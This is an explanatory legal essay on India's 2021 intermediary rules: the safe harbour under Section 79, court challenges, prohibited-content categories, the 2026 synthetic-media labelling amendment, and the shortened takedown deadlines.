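# India's Intermediary Rules of 2021: where they came from and what they require

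## Why did India write new rules for online platforms in 2021, and on what legal power?

The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* ("the Rules") set out what online platforms in India must do to avoid legal liability for what their users post. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them in the Gazette of India on 25 February 2021 as notification G.S.R. 139(E), replacing a shorter set from 2011. The Rules also contain a code of ethics for online news sites and streaming services, and since an amendment of February 2026 they have been India's main legal instrument on deepfakes.

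The Rules are delegated legislation, which means the government made them under powers given by a statute, in this case the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). Parliament did not have to approve them, though it can annul them. They are valid only as far as the IT Act authorises them, and litigants have been asking Indian courts since 2021 whether the Act authorises all of them.

### The safe harbour in Section 79

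The IT Act's term for a platform is "intermediary". Its definition, reproduced in Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026), covers anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or who provides a service with respect to that record. This includes telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces and cyber cafés, as well as social networks.

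Section 79 of the Act gives these businesses an exemption, usually called the safe harbour. It works in three steps:

1. Whatever any other law provides, an intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available (Section 79(1)).
2. The exemption has conditions (Section 79(2)). The intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or else refrain from starting the transmission, choosing its receiver, and selecting or modifying its contents. On top of that, it must observe "due diligence" and any other guidelines that the central government prescribes.
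3. The intermediary loses the exemption if it conspired in or aided the unlawful act. It also loses it if it learns, through "actual knowledge" or a government notification, that someone is using material on its systems to commit an unlawful act, and then fails to remove that material quickly (Section 79(3)).

If a platform loses the safe harbour, a prosecutor or plaintiff still has to show that it broke some other law, such as one on defamation or obscenity. But a company that carries posts from hundreds of millions of people can hardly risk prosecution or a lawsuit over each post, so in practice the conditions for keeping the safe harbour work much like commands.

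A platform that deletes abusive posts is arguably "selecting" information, and so endangering its exemption from liability. Rule 3(1)(d) addresses this with a proviso that a platform does not breach the conditions of Section 79(2) when it removes content on a court order, on a user's complaint or voluntarily under its own terms. The proviso does not cover ranking or recommending posts, which looks at least as much like selection.

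For years it was unclear whether the safe harbour covered copyright infringement, because a separate section of the Act preserves the rights of copyright and patent holders. The Delhi High Court held in *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* that it does, but the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore, thought the exact standard was still unclear after the ruling.

### From the Baazee.com case to *Shreya Singhal*

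The first version of Section 79, from 2000, was much weaker. It protected "network service providers" against liability under the IT Act alone, and only if they could prove that they had not known of the offence or had exercised all due diligence. In 2004 a user of the auction site Baazee.com offered an obscene video clip for sale, and the police arrested the site's chief executive, Avnish Bajaj. Parliament enacted the present Section 79 in a 2008 amendment. Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, traces the new section to outrage in the Indian media over Bajaj's prosecution. The drafters took their principles from the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000. Dara considers the borrowing incomplete, because the directive sets different conditions for companies that merely carry data, cache it or host it, and the Indian regime did not clearly separate these.

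On 11 April 2011 the government defined due diligence in the Information Technology (Intermediaries Guidelines) Rules, 2011 ("the 2011 Rules"). An affected person could complain in writing or by signed email, and the platform then had thirty-six hours to act against anything on a list of forbidden content, which included undefined terms such as "disparaging" and "grossly harmful". The platform also had to keep the removed material for ninety days for investigators and appoint a grievance officer. Nobody had to inform the person who had posted the material, and there was no procedure for restoring it.

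Dara noticed that the 2011 Rules already stretched the parent statute. Section 79 uses the phrase "receiving actual knowledge", but under the Rules it was enough that the intermediary had obtained knowledge "by itself" or that any affected person had written to it.

He then tested how platforms handled such complaints. While at the Centre for Internet and Society on a Google policy fellowship, he sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven prominent intermediaries: two search services, three hosts, and two companies that were both. He varied the notices to find out which steps in the process led to the removal of lawful speech. In one, he demanded that a search engine remove three links from its results for "online gambling", citing the 2011 Rules' ban on content "relating or encouraging money laundering or gambling" and gambling statutes of 1867 and 1955. Six of the seven intermediaries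 over-complied with the notices.

Dara chose only seven companies, using criteria he kept secret so that readers could not identify the companies. Google also had an interest in lighter liability. The result of six out of seven therefore can't be used to estimate how often Indian platforms gave in to bad complaints. But the incentive to give in is clear without a sample, because a platform risked a lawsuit if it ignored a notice and only an annoyed user if it deleted a lawful post. Dara acknowledged that some institutions might consider his method unethical, and replied that people criticised the 2011 Rules partly because they had no safeguard against false notices.

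In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, decided on 24 March 2015, the Supreme Court struck down Section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages. The Court upheld Section 79 and the 2011 Rules, which the petitioners had also challenged, but read them narrowly. Under that reading, an intermediary has "actual knowledge" only when a court order or a government notification requires it to remove something. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies such as Google and Facebook would have to decide which of millions of requests were legitimate. The Court added that orders and notifications must stay within the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2) of the Constitution, such as public order, defamation and the security of the state.

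Keller, in *Filtering out free speech*, calls the judgment one of the defining rulings of modern internet law because it left courts and government agencies, instead of companies, to decide what is illegal. The ruling clearly improved protection against private complaints, since Dara's notices would no longer have put anybody's safe harbour at risk. It did less to protect against complaints from the state, because a government agency can send a notification without going before a judge.

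Rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 Rules adopts the Court's holding by defining actual knowledge as a court order or a notification under Section 79(3)(b). It then lists the Article 19(2) grounds for restricting speech and adds a catch-all for information "prohibited under any law for the time being in force". This catch-all is hard to reconcile with the limit the Court had set.

### The 2018 draft and the government's reasons

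MeitY published a draft revision of the 2011 Rules on 24 December 2018. According to ICNL, a non-profit that works on civil-society law, the draft would have required intermediaries to monitor for "unlawful" content and remove it on their own initiative, make the creators of content traceable, and respond quickly to takedown notices. Critics thought the monitoring duty was infeasible and probably unconstitutional. The duty was also hard to reconcile with *Shreya Singhal*, because a company that must find and delete unlawful posts unprompted has to decide for itself which ones are unlawful.

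The final Rules kept both ideas in a reduced form. Only the largest platforms must "endeavour" to detect certain material automatically, and only large messaging services must be able to trace a message to its first sender.

The government explained its reasons for the rules on the day it published them, in the Press Information Bureau's (2021) *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules 2021*. It first cited third-party estimates of 530 million Indian users for WhatsApp, 448 million for YouTube, 410 million for Facebook, 210 million for Instagram and 17.5 million for Twitter. The harms it then listed were persistent false news, morphed images of women and "revenge porn", recruitment of terrorists, financial fraud, incitement to violence, disrespect to religious sentiments, and companies using social media to fight their rivals.

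A separate complaint was about the platforms' own power. Users had no dependable way to get a grievance settled, and someone who had spent years building a profile could lose it without a hearing. This complaint called for platforms to be less arbitrary about what they removed, while the other called for them to remove more, and the Rules contain duties of both kinds.

The Press Information Bureau also listed occasions on which other institutions had pressed for action:

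- In July 2018, after a debate in the Rajya Sabha (the upper house of Parliament) on fake news and the misuse of social media, the minister promised to strengthen the law.
- In December 2018 the Supreme Court observed, in a case that the anti-trafficking group Prajwala had prompted, that the government might frame guidelines to eliminate child pornography and rape videos from hosting platforms.
- In September 2019 the Court directed MeitY to give a timeline for completing the new rules.
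- In February 2020 a Rajya Sabha committee on pornography recommended that platforms be able to identify the first originator of such material.

This is decent support for some of Part II, which covers intermediaries. But the Prajwala order concerned sexual abuse imagery, and in the 2019 order the court only asked when a process already under way would finish. Neither order is relevant to the regulation of news websites.

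MeitY received 171 comments on its draft and 80 counter-comments. The draft covered only intermediaries, so that consultation did not address the provisions on publishers. For those provisions, the Press Information Bureau cites meetings that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting held with streaming companies in Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai over a year and a half, as well as complaints from parents, film-makers, politicians and civil society.

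### What the Rules contain

Part I contains the definitions. Part II, which MeitY administers, sets out the due diligence required of every intermediary and the additional duties of "significant social media intermediaries", those with more than five million registered users in India. Under Rule 7, also in Part II, an intermediary that fails to observe the Rules loses its safe harbour. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers Part III, which applies to publishers of news and current affairs, including news aggregators, and of "online curated content", which means streaming services. Part III does not cover printed newspapers, their exact electronic replicas, or individuals who are not publishing as a business.

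Under Rule 9, publishers must follow a Code of Ethics, and complaints about breaches can go through three tiers. In the first, the publisher's own grievance officer has fifteen days to decide. A dissatisfied complainant can then appeal to a self-regulating body set up by publishers and headed by a retired judge or another eminent person. This body must register with the Ministry. It can censure a publisher, require an apology or a disclaimer, or make a streaming service change an age rating.

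The third tier is the government. A committee of officials from seven ministries hears appeals and any other complaint that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting refers to it. The committee can recommend that the Ministry order content deleted or modified. In an emergency, the Ministry's top civil servant can order content blocked without hearing the publisher, and the committee must then take up the matter within forty-eight hours.

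### Does the IT Act authorise all this?

MeitY's notification invokes three provisions of Section 87 of the IT Act. Section 87(1) is a general power to make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act", and Section 87(2) lists particular subjects. Clause (z) of that list covers the procedure and safeguards for blocking public access to information under Section 69A, which the government uses to issue direct blocking orders. Clause (zg) covers the guidelines that intermediaries must observe under Section 79(2). Versions that circulated before publication have another title and cite other enabling sections, so the gazette text is the one to use.

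A rule cannot go further than the statute behind it. PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit in Delhi that analyses legislation for members of Parliament, argued in 2021 that the Rules may do so by regulating significant social media intermediaries as a class, regulating online publishers, and imposing a duty to identify the first originator of a message. The Centre for Internet and Society also recommended amendments to keep the Rules constitutional. It had made a related complaint that the older rules, which were supposed to set conditions for an exemption, also imposed duties such as reporting cyber security incidents. The 2021 Rules retain that reporting duty.

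The objection is weaker against most of Part II than it first appears. Although the IT Act refers only to "intermediaries", and never to a "social media intermediary" or "significant social media intermediary", Section 79(2) lets the government prescribe guidelines without requiring them to be the same for everyone. The government can reasonably require more of a company with 400 million users than of a cyber café. Dara had criticised the lack of distinctions in 2011, although he meant distinctions by function, and the Rules distinguish by size.

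Some of the duties are harder to defend as guidelines for intermediaries. Rule 4 makes a named employee, the Chief Compliance Officer, liable in proceedings when the company fails in its due diligence. The tracing duty relies on orders under Section 69, which covers interception and decryption. Section 87(2) has a separate clause, (y), for making rules under Section 69, but the notification does not cite it.

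The objection has force against Part III. A news site that publishes its own articles is not hosting them for somebody else, so for those articles it is not an intermediary, has no safe harbour to lose, and falls outside clause (zg). That leaves clause (z), which concerns blocking. Section 69A allows the government to direct one of its own agencies or an intermediary to block public access, on listed grounds such as the security of the state. Under Rule 15 the Ministry can also direct publishers, and can have them delete or modify content. The apologies, disclaimers and age ratings in Part III have no connection with blocking. Whatever clause (z) does not cover has to rest on the general power in Section 87(1), and the government must then name the provision of the Act that a code of journalistic ethics carries out.

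According to the Press Information Bureau, the government gives two reasons for regulating digital media under the IT Act. The first is that the Act governs digital platforms, so the "overall architecture" for digital media belongs under it, even with another ministry in charge. The second is fairness: newspapers are already subject to the Press Council of India's norms of journalistic conduct, and television to the Programme Code under the cable television law, so the government says the Rules only extend the same standards to online competitors to create a "level playing field". Fairness may be a good reason for Parliament to pass a statute on digital news, but it is a weak argument about delegated power, because the norms for print and television rest on their own statutes, each with its own means of enforcement.

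### The challenges in court

The Bombay High Court largely agreed on 14 August 2021, in a case brought by the publisher of the news site *The Leaflet* (*Agij Promotion of Nineteenonea Media v. Union of India*). It stayed Rule 9(1), the duty to follow the Code of Ethics, and Rule 9(3), which establishes the three tiers. The judges provisionally found that Rule 9 intruded on free speech and went beyond the IT Act. They left emergency blocking in force because similar provisions had existed since 2009. A month later the Madras High Court endorsed the stay and remarked, as quoted by Amnesty International, that government oversight of this kind could "rob the media of its independence". The Kerala High Court also granted interim protection, as the Supreme Court Observer reports in *Transfer of IT Rules Challenges*. Several benches therefore thought the objection serious, but all of these orders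 are interim and do not finally decide it.

In July 2021, the government asked the Supreme Court to take over the cases against the rules. On 22 March 2024, the Court instead sent more than a dozen petitions to the Delhi High Court to avoid contradictory judgments, according to ThePrint's *SC transfers pleas against IT Rules 2021 to Delhi HC*. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, had counted seventeen challenges by then, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court transfers challenges to IT Rules 2021*. In the same order, the Supreme Court of India (2024) closed the related appeals against a High Court's interim order without ruling on them, and left the government free to seek relief in the Delhi High Court.

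The Delhi High Court listed the transferred petitions for 14 August 2024, the Deccan Herald reported. The Madras High Court later also forwarded its two cases, according to TelecomLive's *Madras High Court transfers cases against IT, Cable TV Rules*. In April 2026, Amnesty International still counted the Bombay and Madras cases among the undecided ones.

A further draft from MeitY would widen the Rules where their legal basis is most in doubt. It would extend the government tier of Part III to news and current affairs content that ordinary users post. A new Rule 3(4) would make compliance with any written advisory, guideline or standard operating procedure from MeitY part of due diligence under Section 79. The ministry would thus be using the power Parliament delegated to it, which the present Rules may already strain, to give itself further power. In its submission on the draft, Amnesty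 International called for both changes to be withdrawn. It objected to Rule 3(4) because such executive directions receive none of the scrutiny that a statute or formal rule does.

Petitioners are still filing new cases in the Delhi High Court. In November 2026 the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, challenged the validity of Rule 4(4), on automated detection, after the alleged blocking of posts with Rahul Gandhi's name or photograph (Thapliyal, 2026, *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking*). The legal news site LiveLaw has also petitioned the court because users in India can no longer see two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings (LiveLaw, 2026).

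The Supreme Court is handling the dispute over takedown notices separately. X Corp, the owner of the social network X, argues that Section 79(3)(b) only describes how an intermediary loses an exemption and gives officials no power to order removals, so they must use Section 69A and its safeguards. A single judge of the Karnataka High Court rejected X Corp's challenge in September 2025, and the company appealed. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed that appeal and three other High Court cases, as Bar and Bench report in *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. A batch of petitions led by the Software Freedom Law Centre against Section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d) came before the Court on 30 November 2026. The judges agreed that the matter needed a detailed hearing and adjourned it, according to Choudhury in *The more senior advocates we designate,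 the more adjournments and pass-overs happen*.

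## What must every platform do, and which content must it forbid?

Rule 3(1) applies to every intermediary. The first duty, in clause (a), is to publish terms of use, a privacy policy and a user agreement prominently on the website or app. Clause (b) then prescribes part of their contents. In the version that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology notified in February 2021, these documents had to tell users not to post, store or share information that:

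1. belongs to somebody else, where the user has no right to it;
2. is defamatory, libellous, obscene, pornographic, paedophilic, invasive of privacy, insulting or harassing on the basis of gender, "racially or ethnically objectionable", encourages money laundering or gambling, or is otherwise unlawful;
3. is "harmful to child";
4. infringes a patent, trademark, copyright or similar right;
5. violates any law in force;
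6. misleads the recipient about where a message came from, or is something the user knows to be patently false or misleading but that people may reasonably take as fact;
7. impersonates another person;
8. threatens India's unity, security, foreign relations or public order, incites a serious offence, obstructs an investigation, or insults another nation;
9. contains a virus or other malicious code;
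10. is "patently false and untrue" and meant to mislead or harass somebody for money, or to injure them.

### A ban in the terms of service

In 2021, clause (b) required a platform only to tell its users not to post the listed content. A user who posted it anyway broke a contract with the platform, but did not break the law unless a statute also covered the post. The platform could delete the post or close the account, but clause (b) did not require it to do either. Duties to remove content came from court orders, government notifications and certain complaints.

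Much of the list repeats existing prohibitions. Copyright infringement and malware are already unlawful, and the IT Act itself punishes cheating by impersonation and publishing obscene material, child sexual abuse material or private images.

Other entries cover lawful speech. The Rules forbid content harmful to children, defined as anyone under eighteen, but do not explain what counts as harmful, so a frank article about drug use or a war photograph might qualify. The sixth category covers knowing falsehoods on any subject, although India has no general offence of saying something false. The ban on impersonation has no exception for parody accounts, and whether a post is "racially or ethnically objectionable" depends a good deal on the reader.

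The overbreadth objection is that the government put such phrases into private contracts because it could not make them criminal offences after the Supreme Court struck down Section 66A in *Shreya Singhal* over similarly loose wording. A user whose post is removed under those contracts has no prosecution to contest and no official order to challenge. The 2021 text gives the government a decent answer, because clause (b) only required a notice, and a platform that left a lawful but "objectionable" post online had not breached it.

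### From notice to "reasonable efforts"

That answer became much weaker on 28 October 2022. Under MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2022* (2022), a platform must still inform users, now in the user's choice of English or any language in the Eighth Schedule to the Constitution. It must also "make reasonable efforts to cause the user" not to post anything on the list. A new phrase in clause (a) obliges it to "ensure compliance" with its own terms.

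According to Legality Simplified, the government made the change after complaints about how platforms acted, or failed to act, when users objected to content or lost their accounts. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that platforms usually bind their users by contract, and that it was unclear whether they would now need additional tools. The amendment does not define reasonable effort, so platforms still have the incentive to delete too much that they had under the 2011 Rules. The duty also revives the conflict with *Shreya Singhal* raised by the 2018 draft's monitoring duty.

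MeitY shortened the list to nine categories at the same time. It deleted "defamatory" and "libellous", which was sensible because a platform can rarely tell whether an accusation is true. Defamation is still a crime in India, however, so the list arguably still covers defamatory posts as content that violates a law. MeitY also added content that promotes enmity between religious or caste groups with intent to incite violence.

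MeitY changed the rules on falsehood less carefully. It removed the tenth category, which had required an intent to gain or to injure, and kept the broader sixth. The sixth had covered only statements that people might reasonably take as fact, which protected satire, but MeitY cut that condition too. The writer of a spoof news report knows that it is false and intends to publish it, so on a literal reading the ban now covers the spoof.

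In April 2023 the government extended the category to any statement about its own business that an official fact-check unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged this in the Bombay High Court. The government replied that it was concerned with false facts and would leave opinion and satire alone. Two judges disagreed, and in September 2024 a third sided with the challengers, partly because the amendment did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading". The Court struck down the addition. The category's older wording remains, and it does not define "misleading" either.

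The 2022 amendment also added clause (n), which requires platforms to respect citizens' constitutional rights, including those in Articles 14 (equality), 19 (free speech and other freedoms) and 21 (life and liberty). A user whose lawful post is removed could argue that the platform breached this clause, while a complainant could argue under clause (b) that the platform should have removed the post sooner. The Rules do not specify which duty takes priority.

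### Records, investigators and security

The other general duties have attracted less argument, though some of them matter a good deal for privacy:

- **Reminders.** A platform had to remind users at least once a year that it may remove their content or end their access if they break its terms. Since February 2026 it must do this at least every three months, in clear and simple language, as SCC Online (2026) reports.
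- **Preservation.** When a platform removes content, it must keep the content and associated records for 180 days for investigators, twice as long as under the 2011 Rules. A court or an authorised agency can require longer. The platform must also keep the details that a user gave at registration for 180 days after the account closes.
- **Help to investigators.** A platform has at most 72 hours to give an authorised government agency information or assistance. The agency must ask in writing and state its purpose, but it need not go to a judge, and the request can concern an offence under any law, however minor.
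- **Security.** A platform must follow the security practices that the government prescribed in 2011, and report cyber security incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. It may not knowingly alter its systems in order to get round the law.

Clause (e) limits the duty to take content down. Automatic, temporary storage during transmission, without human or algorithmic editorial control, does not count as hosting. This partly addresses Dara's complaint about caching and hosting.

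### Why the list came to govern deepfakes

The Rules did not mention AI when convincing AI-generated videos of Indian celebrities began to circulate in 2023. But platforms already had to discourage users from impersonating others or knowingly spreading false information. MeitY could therefore apply the Rules to deepfakes, since a fake video of an actress impersonates her, and a person who presents it as real knowingly spreads something false.

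It did so through advisories, which are letters telling companies how the ministry reads the law. On 7 November 2023, shortly after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread online, MeitY told large platforms to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes. On 26 December it told all intermediaries to explain the Rule 3(1)(b) categories to users when they register, and to remind users of them when they log in or upload content.

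In its advisory of 1 March 2024, MeitY went well beyond the list and told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to users in India. After the industry protested, MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement and asking for labels instead. The first version had little legal basis, because neither the IT Act nor the Rules gives the government power to license AI models.

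The existing categories covered deepfakes that deceive or impersonate, but they did not require platforms to mark lawful but realistic synthetic videos. MeitY published a draft amendment on this in October 2025 and notified the final version on 10 February 2026, which took effect on 20 February.

### What counts as synthetic, and what a label must do

The amendment defines "synthetically generated information" in a new Rule 2(1)(wa), which Nishith Desai Associates (2026), a law firm that had commented on the draft, quotes in full. Content must meet four conditions:

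1. It is audio, visual or audio-visual.
2. Somebody used a computer to create or alter it artificially or algorithmically.
3. It appears to be "real, authentic or true".
4. It depicts a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

A cartoon made with AI does not meet the fourth condition. A video faked with conventional editing software can meet all four, because the definition does not require AI. The definition does not cover AI-generated text, as Freshfields notes, so a fabricated news article needs no label, though it may still fall under the older category on falsehood.

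The definition has three exceptions. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or compression, that does not materially change the meaning of the original. The second covers documents, presentations, and educational or research material prepared in good faith, provided that the result is not a false document or record. The third covers work done solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, such as subtitles. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, also excludes blurring a face or number plate from the definition, which does cover an AI-generated picture of a real person at an event that never took place.

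Platforms that let people create or share synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to stop users from making or sharing prohibited kinds: child sexual abuse material, intimate images published without consent and other obscene content, forged documents, material that helps people obtain or make weapons or explosives, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Other synthetic content that meets the definition must carry a prominent label, which for audio means a spoken disclosure at the start.

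The final rules set no minimum size or duration for the label. In its October 2025 draft, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed that a label cover at least ten percent of the visible area, or the first ten percent of a sound recording, and some summaries of the law still give that figure. According to Nishith Desai Associates, platforms can choose the size and format, as long as users can immediately recognise the content as synthetic.

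Where technically feasible, a platform must also embed permanent metadata or a similar marker, including a unique identifier for the computer resource used to make the content. It must not let anyone remove or suppress the label or metadata, so it may not offer, in one of MeitY's examples, a "remove watermark" button. LawStreet Journal places the label and metadata duties in Rule 3(3)(a)(ii) and the ban on removal in Rule 3(3)(b). The ban can apply only to a platform's own features. A user can still make a copy without the metadata by filming a screen with a phone, and cropping may remove the label too.

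The draft applied only to services that help people create or alter synthetic content. The final version also applies to services that merely help people publish or share it, and Nishith Desai Associates thinks these could include messaging apps and cloud storage. The firm also expects disputes over satire and re-enactments, since people differ on what looks real.

It is harder to distinguish content that a platform must label from content it must block, because both look real by definition. Whether a re-enactment is lawful or prohibited as "deceptive" depends on how the maker presents it and what viewers are likely to believe, and an automated tool that examines the file can't detect much of that. Platforms will probably block some material that a label would have made harmless.

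Platforms that handle synthetic content must warn users about the consequences of misuse, including criminal penalties, loss of the account, and disclosure of the user's identity to the victim. According to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026), the warning must mention statutes including the penal code, the law on child sexual offences and the Representation of the People Act, which governs elections. In two places, the notification mistakenly cited only the new code of criminal procedure. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) added the penal code on 26 February, six days after the rules took effect.

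### What a platform loses under Rule 7

Under Rule 7, an intermediary that breaches any of these duties loses the safe harbour and becomes "liable for punishment under any law for the time being in force". The 2021 text named the Indian Penal Code as one such law, and the February 2026 amendment replaced this with the code's successor, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita.

Rule 7 creates no offence and sets no fine, although its wording sounds like a penalty. If a platform never sends its quarterly reminders and a user posts a forged certificate there, the platform can no longer rely on Section 79 as a defence if it is prosecuted. The prosecutor must still prove that the platform itself committed an offence, with whatever knowledge or intent that offence requires, and may well fail.

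Rule 7 also provides no procedure for declaring that a platform has lost its protection. In July 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its immunity because it had not appointed the officers that Rule 4 requires. That was the government's legal position, and a court would have had to rule on it in a case about particular content.

The rule is also disproportionate. Read literally, it treats a missed reminder the same as a refusal to remove child abuse material, and it does not limit the loss of immunity to the content connected with the failure. A court might well read such a limit into it, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that, so even the vaguest duties in Rule 3 carry considerable force.

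### The draft that would make advisories binding

Rule 7 does not currently apply to advisories, because they are not part of the Rules. The proposed Rule 3(4) would change this by making compliance with advisories part of due diligence. Under MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), dated 30 March, each advisory would have to state its legal basis, whom it covers and what they must do. It would also have to be consistent with the IT Act and the Rules. MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural" and allowed fifteen days for comments.

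The Software Freedom Law Centre's (SFLC.in) *Initial Statement* (2026) disputes that description. It shares Amnesty International's objection about scrutiny, noting that formal rules must be laid before Parliament for thirty days, and adds that until now companies could ignore an advisory without legal consequences. The Centre also fears secrecy, citing the directions to install the government's Sanchar Saathi app on all devices, which officials never made public. The draft would require MeitY to put advisories in writing but not to publish them.

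The conditions in the draft improve on the practice of 2023 and 2024. The March 2024 demand for permission to offer AI models would probably not have met them, since it had no basis in the Act. But to contest such an advisory, a company would have had to disobey it and risk its safe harbour, or go to court, and most would presumably have complied in the meantime.

The Centre's objection on data retention is weaker. Under the draft, the 180-day periods would not displace longer ones under other laws, which the Centre argues would erode the right to have personal data erased. But the 180-day duty has existed since 2021, and the data protection statute already exempts data that another law requires a company to keep.

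The draft would extend Part III to ordinary users, and its reach would depend on the term "news and current affairs content". The Rules define this as newly received or noteworthy material, especially about recent political, economic or cultural events, which describes a large share of what people post. The government's committee now hears complaints about breaches of the Code of Ethics. The draft would let it take up any "matter" that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting refers to it, and drops the mention of the Code for those matters. Officials could therefore consider a user's post without a complaint or a stated standard to judge it by. The Centre also regards the change as a way around the pending court cases against Part III.

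In August 2026 an official said that MeitY might notify the rule on advisories separately from the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). MeitY appears to have notified neither proposal by early December.

MeitY has meanwhile kept issuing advisories. In October, before planned protests, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) describes another advisory, which calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users and tell them what the alleged violation was. This would help users contest removals. Rule 3(4) would make this advisory enforceable, along with the others.

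### Should ranking end the safe harbour?

Officials are also considering a change to the safe harbour itself. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the central government questioned whether Meta counts as an intermediary for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. By November officials were considering a broader change. A senior official quoted in Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) argued that a company whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress posts "is no longer just a pipeline". Under the proposal, only services that carry messages between users without interfering with them would keep the blanket exemption.

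The talks are preliminary. Business Standard's sources said the change would first need a consultation and an amendment to the IT Act. This suggests officials read the current Section 79 as protecting ranked feeds, despite its condition about selecting information.

The officials are right that a company that chooses what each user sees has more influence over the harm a post does than a telephone network has. But almost every large social network ranks posts, and every search engine ranks results. If these companies became liable for everything they rank, they would have strong reasons to remove anything doubtful, as most of the companies in Dara's test did under a much milder threat.

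The proposal could also weaken the Rules. A company with no exemption to lose would have little reason under Section 79 to send reminders, label synthetic videos or discourage the listed content, unless Parliament made those duties mandatory, with their own penalties.

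## How quickly must content come down, and who can demand it?

The Rules set separate deadlines for court orders, government notices and complaints from the public. MeitY shortened all of them in the amendment it notified on 10 February 2026 (Bar & Bench, 2026). The new three-hour limit has been in force since 20 February, though some accounts still describe it as a proposal.

| What the platform receives | Rule | Limit in February 2021 | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
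|---|---|---|---|
| Court order or takedown notice | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including "artificially morphed images" | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Request to remove most kinds of content on the Rule 3(1)(b) list | 3(2)(a)(i), proviso | 15 days (72 hours from October 2022) | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 3(2)(a)(i) | 15 days | 7 days |

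In its FAQ, MeitY attributes the amendment to the spread of realistic synthetic media, such as cloned voices and AI-generated intimate images. This material can do most of its damage within hours. But the new time limits apply to all content, including posts written by people. They also apply to every intermediary at any time of day, so a forum with one moderator that receives a notice at 11 pm has until 2 am to comply.

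### What the Grievance Officer does

Every intermediary must publish the name and contact details of a Grievance Officer and explain how to complain. The Rules let any "user or a victim" complain, so a person who appears in a post does not need an account. The complaint can be about a breach of Rule 3 or any other matter concerning the service, so people can use the same procedure to seek a post's removal or to contest the loss of their own post or account.

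The officer must acknowledge a complaint within twenty-four hours and decide it by the deadline in the table. The officer also receives and acknowledges orders from courts and the government.

The urgent category introduced in 2022 covers requests to remove content on the Rule 3(1)(b) list, except complaints about ownership, intellectual property or a general breach of law. It includes complaints that a post is knowingly false, which can be as hard to judge as the excluded complaints. The officer must resolve such a complaint within thirty-six hours, but can do so by rejecting it.

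### A morphed image and a political video

Suppose a woman finds that a social network is hosting a morphed image that shows her naked. At 10 am on 7 December 2026, she or somebody acting for her reports the link to the platform. She needs no court order, and she doesn't have to prove that the image is fake, because Rule 3(2)(b) applies to anything that is "prima facie" of this kind. By noon the platform must take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove the image or disable access to it. It must then preserve the image and the associated records for investigators until 5 June 2027, 180 days later. If the image is also on other sites, she has to complain to each of them.

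Suppose the police object to a video in which a citizen accuses a state government of corruption. At 11 am, an authorised officer sends the platform a notice, claiming that the video threatens public order. The platform must remove the video by 2 pm to keep its safe harbour, and must preserve it for 180 days. The Rules don't require anyone to hear the person who made the video or even to tell her about the notice.

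The three-hour deadline is much easier to defend for an intimate image than for a video that criticises a government. A moderator can usually recognise an intimate image by looking at it, and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to keep it online. Whether the video is unlawful depends on its context and on the statute cited by the officer demanding its removal, and that officer may work for the government it criticises. A platform can carry out the instruction in three hours but can seldom get legal advice about it in that time.

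The two-hour limit can also affect political speech, because Rule 3(2)(b) covers "impersonation in an electronic form" even when no nudity is involved. A minister shown in an AI-generated caricature could complain under the rule as a private individual. The platform would then have two hours to decide whether the caricature is impersonation.

### The appeal committees

An October 2022 amendment added Rule 3A, which lets a person who disagrees with a Grievance Officer's decision appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. According to Indian Infrastructure's *Government notifies amendments to IT Rules 2021*, the amendment required the central government to establish at least one committee within three months. The government set up three in January 2023. It appoints each committee's chairperson and two other members. One of these three people is an official, and the other two are meant to be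 independent.

The complainant has thirty days to appeal, and the committee should try to decide within another thirty. The appeal takes place entirely online, and the platform must comply with the result. This is an improvement for someone who has lost an account, since the alternative was usually a lawsuit. But an appeal is too slow for the woman in the example if the platform refuses her request.

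The obvious objection to the committees is that the government selects their members, who decide whether posts about the government stay up. The committees also offer little help against the government's own takedown notices. Rule 3A allows appeals against Grievance Officers' decisions but gives the committees no express power to cancel a notice, so the maker of the political video would probably have to go to a High Court.

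### Takedown notices and blocking orders

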